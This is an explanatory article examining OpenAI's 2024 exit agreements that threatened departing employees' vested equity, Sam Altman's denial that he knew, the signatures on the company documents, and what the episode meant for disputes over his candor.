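# Did Sam Altman know about OpenAI's equity threats to departing employees? His May 2024 denial and the signed documents

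## What did OpenAI ask departing employees to sign?

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was threatening to take away equity that departing employees had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on X a day later and wrote of the equity provision that he "did not know this was happening". Four days after that, Vox published company documents signed by Altman and other executives.

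Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and runs it. Its board fired him in November 2023, but he returned within days. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI was a private company valued at about $80 billion, and a nonprofit controlled its for-profit business. Many early employees held stakes worth millions of dollars that they could not freely sell, which gave the exit papers leverage over them.

### Vesting, units and tender offers

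Technology firms give employees equity, a stake in the company, as a large part of their pay. It vests over time, meaning that employees earn it gradually by staying. OpenAI's employees held their equity through an entity called Aestas, governed by OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the "company agreement". On the standard schedule, nothing vested until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant vested, and the rest followed in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Kelsey Piper, who reported the story for Vox, compared vested equity to salary already paid, because people assume that nobody can take it back.

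OpenAI's staff got profit participation units, which are a claim on future profits, rather than ordinary shares. The first page of the company agreement carried a warning that the company "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to try. A holder who wanted money in the foreseeable future had to sell the units.

OpenAI employees could not transfer their equity units without the company's consent. In practice, they could sell through a tender offer, a sale that a private company arranges for holders of its equity. Under the company agreement, the manager of Aestas, itself an OpenAI entity, decided the timing and price of each tender offer, who could take part and how many units they could sell. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), OpenAI had held three rounds by June 2024, in mid-2021, between April and June 2023,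 and between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current staff. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

The sums have grown since, and in a later sale about 600 employees could sell up to $30 million each. Roughly 75 reached the limit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. But a former OpenAI employee who had just started a company and could not sell his vested equity told Fortune (2026) that it was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it".

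### The exit papers

The exit documents that OpenAI (2024) sent to one departing employee begin with a separation letter. Most of the letter covers routine matters: final pay, health insurance, and the return of laptops and key cards. Vesting stopped on the last day of work, and an employee who wanted to keep vested units had 60 days to sign away any legal claims against the company.

The letter also declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" of the entity that held the units, which triggered several terms of the company agreement. Under the most important one, a withdrawn member who did not deliver a general release within 60 days had their units "cancelled and reduced to zero", effective from the day of departure, and had to hand back any profits distributed since. Another term let the company buy out a withdrawn member at any time, at its sole discretion, for "Fair Market Value". Former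 employees told CNBC that they had to report the fair market value of each new grant to the tax authorities as $0, and they asked OpenAI whether it could therefore take the units for nothing. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

The second document was the general release. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over things that have already happened, and OpenAI's version included that promise, covering claims from unpaid bonuses to discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers. In return, the first paragraph provided that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". The release offered no severance pay, and the employee had already earned the equity it offered.

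Besides a release of claims, it contained a non-disparagement clause. The employee promised to refrain from "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, directors, investors and others, where the statement was "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause made exceptions for legally protected rights, such as employees' right to organise, and for court orders and government agencies, but not for true statements. It also had no end date, which is why Piper described the promise as lasting for the rest of a person's life.

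The secrecy clause required the employee to keep the terms of the release "completely confidential", explicitly "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but was liable if any of them talked. A former employee who had promised not to criticise OpenAI therefore could not explain that this was why they kept quiet, and outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee was content or bound by the agreement. After the story broke, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) proposed a public spreadsheet where former staff who were free to speak could say so, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions about the rest.

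Employees who signed could still lose their equity. If OpenAI established that an employee had breached the release, it could recover everything the employee had received under it, including the units, along with its legal fees.

The two sets of terms differed. The clause that set the condition in the company agreement required "a general release of claims" in a form acceptable to the company, and did not mention non-disparagement. A contributor to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued from this that the non-disparagement promise was probably unenforceable, because contract law generally does not let one side add terms without giving the other something in return. The contributor had not seen the contracts or checked California law, so the argument is suggestive at best. It also would have given little reassurance to a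 departing employee with a week to decide and millions of dollars at stake.

### Seven days, and a second threat

The company agreement allowed 60 days for a release, but the release OpenAI sent departing employees became void if they did not sign it within seven. Vox reviewed two cases in which employees asked for more time. One asked for another week to go through the papers, and OpenAI insisted by email on a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

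Most departing employees signed. One who did not sign, and consulted a lawyer, then received different papers. OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his units, but told him that unless he signed the exit documents he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale OpenAI might arrange while it remained private. CNBC saw the same wording, along with a requirement that tender offer participants comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

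Suppose an employee named Maya leaves OpenAI after exactly two years, holding a grant of units worth $4 million at the last tender offer price. A quarter of the grant vested at the end of her first year, and twelve of the remaining thirty-six instalments vested during her second, so she has earned half, or $2 million. She loses the unvested half whatever she does.

- If Maya signs, she keeps the $2 million in units. Under the limits of the earlier rounds she could sell all of them in one tender offer, once OpenAI held one and let her in. She may not disparage the company or tell her friends why, and a proven breach could cost her the units.
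- If she refuses and OpenAI uses the cancellation clause, she has nothing left after 60 days. She is free to criticise the company, though she still has to keep its trade secrets.
- If she refuses and OpenAI bars her from selling, she still owns units with a price of $2 million. She cannot turn them into money unless OpenAI pays out profits, goes public or changes its mind. For the time being she is no richer than if OpenAI had cancelled them.

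In the last case, OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper made this point about Altman's apology, which included that assurance.

It is less clear whether OpenAI ever carried out the second threat. Neither Vox nor CNBC reported a case. OpenAI first told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not address people who had refused to sign. In June a spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been offered the chance to sell, whatever they had signed. OpenAI decided who was eligible, so this left open the possibility that it had excluded some people. Later that month the company changed the rules, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current and former staff would have the same sales limit,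 people who had gone to competitors could join the same offers, and OpenAI would no longer enforce the mandatory buyout at fair market value. Current staff kept priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors wanted to buy.

### Was any of this normal?

Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law about OpenAI's "by the book" defence. She quoted one, the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

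Others thought much of it was ordinary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), a mostly hostile account of the affair, describes a conversation with someone who drafts employment agreements for a living. This person contacted Mowshowitz, before learning of Piper's article on the documents, to argue that OpenAI's conduct was mostly standard practice. In the drafter's view, anyone who gets equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, and anyone who agrees in advance to sign a release without consulting a lawyer has only themselves to blame for what it contains. Even so, the drafter considered the seven-day deadline highly unusual and unacceptable, and said 21 days was more typical. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" over resales but would be "far from the only company" to do so, since private companies usually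 keep a lot of discretion over them.

These defences are reasonable but limited. Non-disparagement clauses are common, and so is tight control over who may resell private equity. But Benton-Hayes objected to the cancellation of vested equity when someone declines to sign. Brayley was talking about resale, and the drafter doesn't defend the cancellation in Mowshowitz's account, so on the published evidence Benton-Hayes's objection stands. No one defends the deadline, although Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI extended it when people pushed back.

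### How the terms came out

The secrecy clause worked for years, and it failed because Daniel Kokotajlo declined to sign. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and quit in April 2024 because, he wrote, he had lost confidence that it "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans). He refused the non-disparagement clause to stay free to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would want to say. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, an earlier post in Mowshowitz's series, it made up 85% of his family's net worth.

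Mowshowitz believes that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. OpenAI's statements refer to people who "didn't sign the departure documents", so others may not have signed either, but Kokotajlo was the one who talked about it.

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and they led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than humans. Sutskever posted a friendly message, while Leike's message was "I resigned." People outside the company spent several days guessing at the reasons, without help from the pair's former colleagues.

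On Friday 17 May, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, offered an explanation for former employees' silence. She had seen the exit agreement and described the lifelong ban on criticism, the secrecy about the ban and the threat to vested equity. She named Kokotajlo as someone who had refused to sign. The explanation fits the wider group of former employees well, but it fits Leike imperfectly, since he published his criticisms that same morning, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

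OpenAI said after publication that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 23 May, the day after Piper published the documents, OpenAI wrote to former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement clauses and promising not to cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. The exceptions were employees whose agreements also barred OpenAI from disparaging them. If OpenAI had cancelled no units, Kokotajlo had kept the ones he thought he was giving up.

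The next day Jacob Hilton, who had left OpenAI a little over a year earlier, said publicly for the first time that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement, and a promise not to disclose it, "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now* reports that he had left on a positive note.

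## What did Altman deny, and whose signatures were on the documents?

Altman replied to Vox's first article on Saturday 18 May 2024, the day after it came out, in a short post on X. The post was as much an admission as a denial. In the text that Vox reprinted, he wrote that:

- OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity".
- It would not do so if people refused to sign a separation agreement or a non-disparagement agreement, because "vested equity is vested equity, full stop".
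- The company's "previous exit docs" had included a provision about cancelling equity, which "should never have been something we had in any documents or communication".
- He "did not know this was happening" and should have.

Altman also wrote that the team had been fixing the standard exit paperwork for about a month, a claim that Zee News reported in *OpenAI Never Clawed Back Any Employee's Vested Equity*. He said former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him.

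### The post against the documents

The documents show that OpenAI had the power to cancel units and threatened to do so. Vox reported no case on 22 May in which OpenAI had cancelled them, so its reporting does not contradict the claim that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity.

Altman's claim that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity is consistent with the threats. Most people signed the release, so OpenAI had no reason to cancel their equity. It could also bar people who refused from selling their equity without cancelling it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known person to refuse, quit in April, and his 60-day deadline had not passed when Altman posted. Even if he had left on 1 April, it would have run until 31 May, almost two weeks after the post. If anyone refused in earlier years, though, Altman's claim implies that OpenAI chose not to apply the cancellation clause to them.

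Altman's promise about the future was narrower than "full stop" suggests. It covered people who declined to sign, but did not mention people who signed and later criticised the company, although OpenAI's general release allowed the company to recover their units for a breach. It also did not address exclusion from tender offers or the forced buyout at "fair market value".

Altman and his critics agreed that a cancellation provision existed. Fortune treated his post as confirmation of what Kokotajlo had been saying. But the post's wording needs two corrections. Altman called the exit papers "previous", but the ones Piper published include a release dated 29 April 2024, less than three weeks before he posted. He also placed the provision in the exit papers, but the company agreement, which governed employees' units while they still worked at OpenAI, had a cancellation clause too.

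The same April release complicates the claim that the team was already fixing the documents. The team may have found the problem by then and been drafting new versions, but OpenAI was still sending out the old ones.

The documents matter most for Altman's statement "i did not know this was happening". Piper paraphrased it as a claim that he did not know OpenAI "had provisions that threatened equity". On that reading, the company agreement is directly relevant because it contains such a provision and Altman signed it. If he meant that he did not know staff were using the provision to pressure departing employees, his signature is weaker evidence against him.

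### Who signed what

The documents carry the signatures of four people, and they did not all sign the same thing.

| Document | What it meant for vested equity | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | The employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| General release, with the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses | The employee kept vested units in return for signing | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
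| Company agreement of 10 April 2023 | Units fell to zero without a release within 60 days, and the manager chose who could sell in tender offers | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Emails about the seven-day deadline | Not signing "could impact your equity" | Representatives whom Vox does not name |
| Later exit papers sent to an employee who had refused | No access to future tender offers without a signature | Vox names no signatory |

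Vox does not report that Altman signed any separation letter, general release or email to a departing employee. Gizmodo blurred this point. It wrote that the leaked documents "suggest Altman did know", and grouped him with other senior executives who it said had signed documents that held equity over former employees. Business Insider more carefully tied Altman's signature to the documents for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity.

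Altman signed the contract that contained the equity cancellation clause, while Lightcap signed the release that contained the non-disparagement clause. The published signatures therefore connect Altman to the equity clause, which was the subject of his denial, but not to the non-disparagement clause.

Kwon's position is in some ways more awkward than Altman's. The company agreement is a long contract full of tax and securities terms, and the cancellation clause is on page 51. The separation letter states the condition in plain English, in a sentence that begins "If you have any vested Units".

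### What the company agreement provided

Late in her reporting, Piper read the company agreement that OpenAI had cited to a former employee as the source of its authority over his equity. She wanted to see whether it gave the company that power and who had set it up. It ended with three signatures, all of them Altman's.

The signature page of OpenAI's agreement supports this. Vox wrote that Altman signed as chief executive of OpenAI, but more exactly he signed as chief executive of OpenAI GP, LLC, the OpenAI entity that managed Aestas. He signed once for OpenAI GP itself and twice for the members of Aestas, who held its units. OpenAI GP acted as the members' "attorney-in-fact", meaning that it had authority to sign in their name. Altman therefore signed both for the entity that held the powers and for the unit holders it could use them against. This may be an ordinary convenience in a company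 with hundreds of unit holders, but it means the signature page is no evidence that they had read the terms.

Vox's phrase "incorporation documents" is a little misleading too. The agreement's title includes the words "amended and restated", which means it replaced an earlier version. Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. Altman may therefore have been renewing old terms in April 2023, but nobody outside the company can tell how much changed without seeing the earlier versions.

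Vox's account of the 60-day clause is accurate, though the text is, if anything, harsher. The units of someone who did not deliver a release "shall be cancelled", which on its face left OpenAI no choice. If an employee died, their estate also had 60 days to sign a release, or the family lost the units.

OpenAI accepted some limits on what it could demand in the release. It could not make people give up their right to indemnification (the company covering certain legal liabilities), payments it had failed to make through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or rights over anything it did after they left. None of these limits expressly ruled out a non-disparagement clause.

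Vox's description of a second clause is too broad. It reported that "any employee who is terminated by the company" could have their vested equity reduced to zero at the company's "sole and absolute discretion". The discretion is real, but the clause applied only when OpenAI removed someone from membership of Aestas on particular grounds:

- OpenAI had decided in good faith that keeping the person as a member would be "materially adverse" to the company or its affiliates, or it had "Cause".
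- The person had become a member in breach of the rules on transfers, or had breached certain assurances given in the agreement.
- The member was an entity with too many owners behind it.

The end of someone's employment was a separate ground for removal and did not trigger this clause. If OpenAI laid off Maya, the hypothetical employee with $2 million in vested units, and removed her from Aestas only because she no longer worked there, it could not use its discretion to wipe out her units. It could still cancel them if she failed to sign a release.

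Suppose instead that she publishes a damaging account of OpenAI's safety practices while she is still a member. OpenAI could argue that her continued membership was materially adverse to its interests. If that argument succeeded, OpenAI could cancel her units as of the publication date and demand back any profits it had paid on them since. She could respond that OpenAI had not decided in good faith, but OpenAI has far more money for lawyers. So Vox overstated who was exposed to this clause, but its phrase for the agreement as a whole, "near-arbitrary authority", is close to accurate.

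The tender offer clause is closer to Vox's description of "absolute discretion" over who could take part. The clause does not contain the word "absolute", but it lets the manager decide "the unitholders and purchasers who may participate" and sets no criteria for the choice. The manager was OpenAI GP, for which Altman signed as chief executive. His signature does not show that he approved using this power against people who refused to sign. Vox reported that it was unclear who had authorised that threat.

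### How OpenAI answered

In an internal message leaked to Vox, Kwon told employees that "the team did catch this ~month ago" and that the long delay before then "is on me". This matches Altman's timeline. But "catch" suggests an error that everyone had missed, and Kwon's signature was on a letter that spelled out the condition.

His public statement was more general. He told Vox that OpenAI was sorry for the distress it had caused "great people who have worked hard for us" and was working to fix the problem as quickly as possible.

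Vox had asked more specifically whether and how the clauses could have got into the company agreement without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer. Vox also asked whether Altman's public statements contradicted the clauses above his signature, and OpenAI did not respond. A company may have legal reasons to avoid such questions, so OpenAI's silence is not an admission that Altman knew. But OpenAI could easily have explained how he came to sign the agreement, for instance by saying that lawyers had prepared it and he had not read the clause, and it did not.

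Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered staff questions about the non-disparagement agreements at the company's weekly meeting on 22 May, the day Vox published the documents. All three had signed one of the documents. Bloomberg's source did not describe what they said about the signatures.

An employee who resigned in early June addressed Altman in a company Slack channel, in a message seen by CNBC. "After fully hearing leadership's responses, my trust in them has been completely broken," the employee wrote, and asked how Altman expected people to trust him with artificial general intelligence after he had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening departing staff.

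Altman has since defended his honesty in general terms, but that does not explain the signatures of April 2023. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports on his May 2026 testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed

Altman had first offered to help worried former employees if they contacted him. Within days, OpenAI was contacting them. In a 23 May memo, which CNBC saw, it acknowledged that the recipient "may have been informed" that keeping vested units required a release with a non-disparagement provision. That is mild wording for a condition OpenAI had put in its separation letter. Besides its promises on vested units and non-disparagement, OpenAI gave up enforcing non-solicitation terms, which restrict former employees from recruiting their old colleagues.

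A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Quartz reported that the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork.

Piper called this a huge step forward from Altman's first apology, but she also wanted OpenAI to commit to not stopping anyone from selling equity because they had refused to sign something or had criticised the company. Former employees were asking for much the same. In late May one of them wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude people from tender offers "under any circumstances" and, if so, which ones. He had not had a reply when CNBC published its report on 11 June. OpenAI's spokesperson told CNBC that eligible people had always been offered the chance to sell and that the company did not expect this to change, but did not promise that it wouldn't.

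OpenAI wrote in an internal document that it handled former employees' sales separately to avoid delaying sales for current staff. It also said that people who had joined competitors sold through private deals because the law required it to give everyone in the same tender offer the same information. In past offers, that information had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its dealings with Microsoft. This is a sensible reason to keep a rival's employees out of the main sale, but it doesn't justify excluding someone for declining to sign a release.

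Later in June OpenAI dropped most of these distinctions. CNBC reported that current and former staff would have equal sales limits, and that OpenAI had committed to revising the equity documents so that they no longer forced anyone to sell at fair market value. The revision matters because a company can break a promise not to use a clause more easily than it can restore a clause it has deleted. CNBC did not report a similar commitment to delete the 60-day cancellation clause, or an explicit promise to let people who had refused to sign take part in sales. Equal limits would not help those people if they still could not sell.

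The new document also did not settle who could take part in donation rounds, which let employees give vested equity to charity and get a tax benefit. OpenAI had indicated that it would probably restrict these rounds to current staff. Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* describes a later email from the company's equity team that opened a round to former employees as well.

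The next sale under the new rules came in December 2024, when SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of equity. Fortune (2024) reported a limit of $10 million for each participant, five times what former employees could sell in at least two earlier rounds. Current staff still had priority. Fortune noted that the looser rules might allow sales by Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, former employees who held senior posts at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. In August 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported plans for a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, with former employees again among the prospective sellers.

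Some evidence also suggests that critics have kept their equity. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, asked a federal court to hear their objections to OpenAI's plan to restructure. In *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), one of them, Todor Markov, said that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. So he still held his stake nearly a year after the memo, while criticizing the company in a sworn declaration. However, he may not have been able to sell it, and Goldman's article does not address that.

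Much less is known about what OpenAI asks people to sign now. The exit papers that Piper published date from before the changes, and reporting from 2025 and 2026 has not produced newer ones. The best recent evidence is indirect. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the three published a critical letter to the company's leadership about a week later. They may have been free to do so because OpenAI had stopped requiring silence, or because they had refused to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause.

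## Could Altman have signed without knowing?

Chief executives sign plenty of long contracts they have not read, and Altman may have signed this one unread. Whether that would make his denial true depends on what he was denying. He might have known about any of three things:

- the clauses in the company agreement that could cancel vested equity
- the wording of the exit papers, which told people to sign a release to keep their units and put a non-disparagement clause in that release
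- the use staff made of that wording, with a seven-day deadline and emailed warnings about equity

Altman's signature is directly relevant only to the clauses in the company agreement. He could have read the cancellation clause closely in April 2023 and still not have learned about the non-disparagement promise, the secrecy or the seven days, because the clause mentions none of them.

"This was happening" could refer to any of the three. Altman had just written about a provision in "our previous exit docs", so grammatically he seems to mean the wording of the exit papers. But people don't usually say a contract term is happening, and the word better fits what staff were doing. He had also just written that the provision should never have been in "any documents or communication", which would include the company agreement.

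Vox read the denial as covering any such provision. Business Insider's *Silicon Valley doesn't seem to be buying Sam Altman's NDA pleas* (2024) said he denied knowing about non-disparagement clauses in exit deals, but he did not write that. His post mentions non-disparagement only where he promises not to cancel the equity of people who refuse to agree to it.

### When did OpenAI notice?

The dates come from several people, and they do not fit together neatly:

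- **2019:** The equity provision came in, by Kwon's account.
- **10 April 2023:** Altman signed the company agreement.
- **February 2024:** OpenAI noticed the problem, according to commentary published that May.
- **Around 20 April 2024:** "The team" caught the problem, if Kwon's "~month ago" is right. Altman's post puts the start of the rewriting at about the same time.
- **29 April 2024:** OpenAI was still using the old wording, in a release that bears this date.
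- **18 May 2024:** Altman posted his denial.

The February date is the least reliable and should not carry much weight. It comes secondhand from the commentary, which attributes it to OpenAI and adds that the company began updating its papers in April. The February date does not appear in Vox's two articles, in Altman's post or in the part of Kwon's message that Vox quoted.

The dates can be reconciled if different people noticed the problem at different times. Someone who handled departures might have raised it in February, and the rewriting might have started in April. That requires a generous reading of Kwon's word "catch", which sounds like discovering the problem rather than starting to fix it. On Kwon's dates, OpenAI kept using the old papers for a little over a week after finding the problem, which is slow but believable, whereas on the February date it kept using them for at least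 two months.

OpenAI's first response to Vox also casts some doubt on whether the company was already rewriting its exit papers. When Piper asked about a change of policy, the spokesperson did not say that a rewrite had been under way for a month. Perhaps nobody had told the press office. Altman mentioned the rewrite the next day.

None of these dates shows when anyone told Altman, and he did not say in his post when he found out. If the team told him in April, he knew about the problem while OpenAI was still sending the old wording, and "did not know" can apply only to the period before that.

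### The duty to read

Courts generally hold people to the contracts they sign, whether or not they have read them, because the other side usually has only the signature to go on. American lawyers call this rule the duty to read. In *Upton v. Tribilcock* (1875), a dispute over a man's subscription for shares in an insurance company, the US Supreme Court said a signer could not escape a contract by pleading that he had not read it. If courts accepted that excuse, "contracts would not be worth the paper on which they are written". Courts do make exceptions, notably for fraud.

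This rule determines the signer's obligations, even when everyone agrees that the signer didn't know what the contract said. It therefore can't show that Altman actually knew about the cancellation clause. He also signed as an officer, so the obligations fell on OpenAI's entities and the unit holders he signed for, not on him personally.

If Altman read only the company agreement, he would not have expected the non-disparagement promise. The contributor to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* who doubted that the promise was enforceable argued that a valid contract needs a "meeting of the minds", and that employees had been warned only that they would have to sign a general release. Even an employee who had read every word on joining would not have expected the promise.

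Altman's signature is weaker evidence of what he knew than it looks, because he would have signed whether he knew about the clause and approved of it or had not read it. The signature does show that the agreement reached him, so he had the chance to know about the clause, and he conceded in his post that he should have known.

### Three readings of the evidence

Altman may have signed a long legal document without reading it, known about the clauses but not how staff used them, or known about both.

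| Evidence | Signed unread | Knew the clauses, not their use | Knew both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's signatures on the company agreement | Fits if he relied on lawyers | Fits | Fits |
| The provision dated from 2019 | Fits well, since nobody needed to explain old text again | Fits, but he had about five years to hear how staff used it | Fits |
| Kwon and Lightcap signed the exit papers | Fits only if neither colleague raised the terms with him | Fits only if neither told him about the pressure | Fits well |
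| Emails called the equity threat "true for everyone" | Fits if staff handled departures without him | Fits on the same condition | Fits well |
| OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested units | Fits | Fits well, since the power looked unused | Fits if the threat was enough |
| OpenAI used the old wording on 29 April 2024 | Fits a slow repair | Fits a slow repair | Fits well |
| OpenAI did not explain how the clauses got in | Slightly awkward, since it could have said he had not read them | Fits, since the truth would have been embarrassing | Fits well |

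The theory that Altman knew everything fits every row, but this gives it only limited support, because a theory that the boss knew will fit almost any company's misconduct. Choosing between the explanations depends largely on how plausible each one was to begin with.

The company agreement gives some support to the possibility that Altman signed it without reading it. The cancellation clause has the bland heading "Release of Claims". Two sections shortly after it contain only the words "Intentionally Omitted", a phrase lawyers use to keep the numbering intact when they delete text. This suggests that whoever prepared the agreement for OpenAI was editing an older document, and that the cancellation clause came from it. Someone evidently worked on that part of the contract, but it was probably a lawyer rather than Altman.

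The main objection is that the clause was too unusual for lawyers to add without telling the executives. According to Business Insider, Naveen Rao, then a vice president at the AI company Databricks, thought it impossible that OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the terms. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety research team at Google DeepMind, said OpenAI seemed to have been caught in a "series of public lies". Neither had inside knowledge and both worked for competitors of OpenAI, but their reactions show how odd the terms looked to people who know the industry.

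I think the objection has real force, but it applies more to 2019 than to 2023.

Altman became chief executive in 2019, the same year Kwon says the provision was introduced. If lawyers ever explained it to him, they most likely did so then. By April 2023 the provision was old text, and a lawyer summarising the new version might have skipped it. But CNBC dates one of OpenAI's tender offers to between April and June 2023, so lawyers may have briefed Altman on the agreement while preparing that sale.

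**Altman may have known about the clauses but not how they were used.** This best fits the word "happening" in his denial. A release of claims protects a company from lawsuits, so he could have seen the clause as serving that purpose without expecting staff to use it to keep departing employees quiet. If OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units, the power to do so would have looked unused.

But the clause cancelled units automatically unless the holder signed a release, so OpenAI had to ask departing holders for one or ignore its own contract. Anyone who understood the clause would have known that people were signing something to keep their equity. Altman could still have been unaware of the release's other terms, the short deadline and the emails. But if he understood the clause, his post saying that it "should never have been something we had" left out that he had knowingly approved it.

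Altman would find it even harder to plead ignorance of the equity threats if he knew that departing employees were promising never to disparage OpenAI. Jacob Hilton wrote that he did not see why anyone would have signed if they had thought it would have "no impact on their equity". An executive who knew about the promises had an obvious reason to ask what the employees were getting in return. No published document shows that Altman knew about them before 2024.

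The best case that Altman knew about both starts with the fact that three other executives signed the exit papers and the practice went on for years. Vox found it hard to understand how the executive team could have signed these papers "without realizing this situation was happening". But that judgement is about the team, and it counts more against Kwon and Lightcap than against Altman.

Altman may also have known about the mutual non-disparagement clauses, which OpenAI left in force. Someone at OpenAI presumably negotiated each one individually, perhaps with a senior person who was leaving, and a chief executive would be most likely to hear about senior departures. But he could have discussed these clauses without discussing a threat to anyone's equity.

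Some of Altman's defenders argued that he was too careful to have done this knowingly, since a strategic executive would have foreseen the outcry if such damaging terms became public. Their argument depends on how likely exposure seemed. The secrecy clause had kept the terms out of the press for years, and they came out because Kokotajlo gave up what he thought was most of his family's wealth. An executive in 2023 could reasonably have bet that nobody would do that.

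The argument is also weakened by Kwon's signature on a letter that stated the threat in plain English. Either he understood the threat and accepted the risk, or he signed a form letter without thinking about it. Senior executives at OpenAI were evidently capable of one or the other, so Altman's reputation for care is weak evidence of which Altman did.

### Was the denial false, careless or a lie?

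A false statement does not match the facts, whatever the speaker believes. It is careless if the speaker believes it but has not taken reasonable trouble to check. To lie, a speaker has to believe that the statement is false and want other people to accept it. Altman's denial could fall into several categories:

- If he meant the cancellation clause and had never read or heard about it, the denial was true. He was careless when he signed the agreement.
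- If he had known about the clause in 2023 but forgotten it by May 2024, the denial was false but not a lie. It was careless, because he had a day after Vox's first article in which to ask for the agreement.
- If he remembered the clause and wanted readers to think he had never known about it, he lied.
- If he remembered the clause but meant only that he had not known how staff were using it, the denial was literally true. Many readers would still have come away with a false belief, and if he intended that, he was being deceptive.

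Records from the time would be the best evidence of whether Altman knew what he was signing. Lawyers often send a busy signer a summary of a contract or a comparison with the previous version. If Altman got a summary in April 2023 that mentioned the cancellation of vested units, his denial, as Piper reads it, would be very hard to defend. If the summary covered only taxes and tender offers, his story would be much more believable. Drafting emails from 2019 could show who asked for the clause and why.

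The signatures on the agreement appear to be electronic, and signing services normally log when a person opened a file and when they signed it. If Altman signed within a minute of opening the agreement, he probably did not read it then, though he could have seen an earlier draft. Messages between Altman, Kwon and Lightcap about particular departures would help show whether Altman knew about the pressure. Messages about the rewriting in April 2024 would show when he found out.

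Vox published nothing of this kind, but that means little because the former employees who supplied the company agreement would not normally have had access to Altman's email. OpenAI could also withhold its lawyers' notes under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice.

Sworn testimony would help too, but less. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury, but without the emails, "I don't remember reading it" is very hard to disprove. Altman testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, where Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Todor Markov, who accused Altman in a sworn declaration of lying to employees about this, could testify to what Altman told staff, but probably not to what Altman had read.

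## How did the episode affect the dispute about Altman's candor?

People were already arguing about Altman's honesty when he posted his denial. Six months earlier, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board had fired him, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement by OpenAI (2023) gave no example of anything he had misstated or withheld.

Four directors decided to fire Altman: Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. They fired him "with barely any explanation" (Fortune, 2023). Hundreds of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and the board rehired him within five days. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

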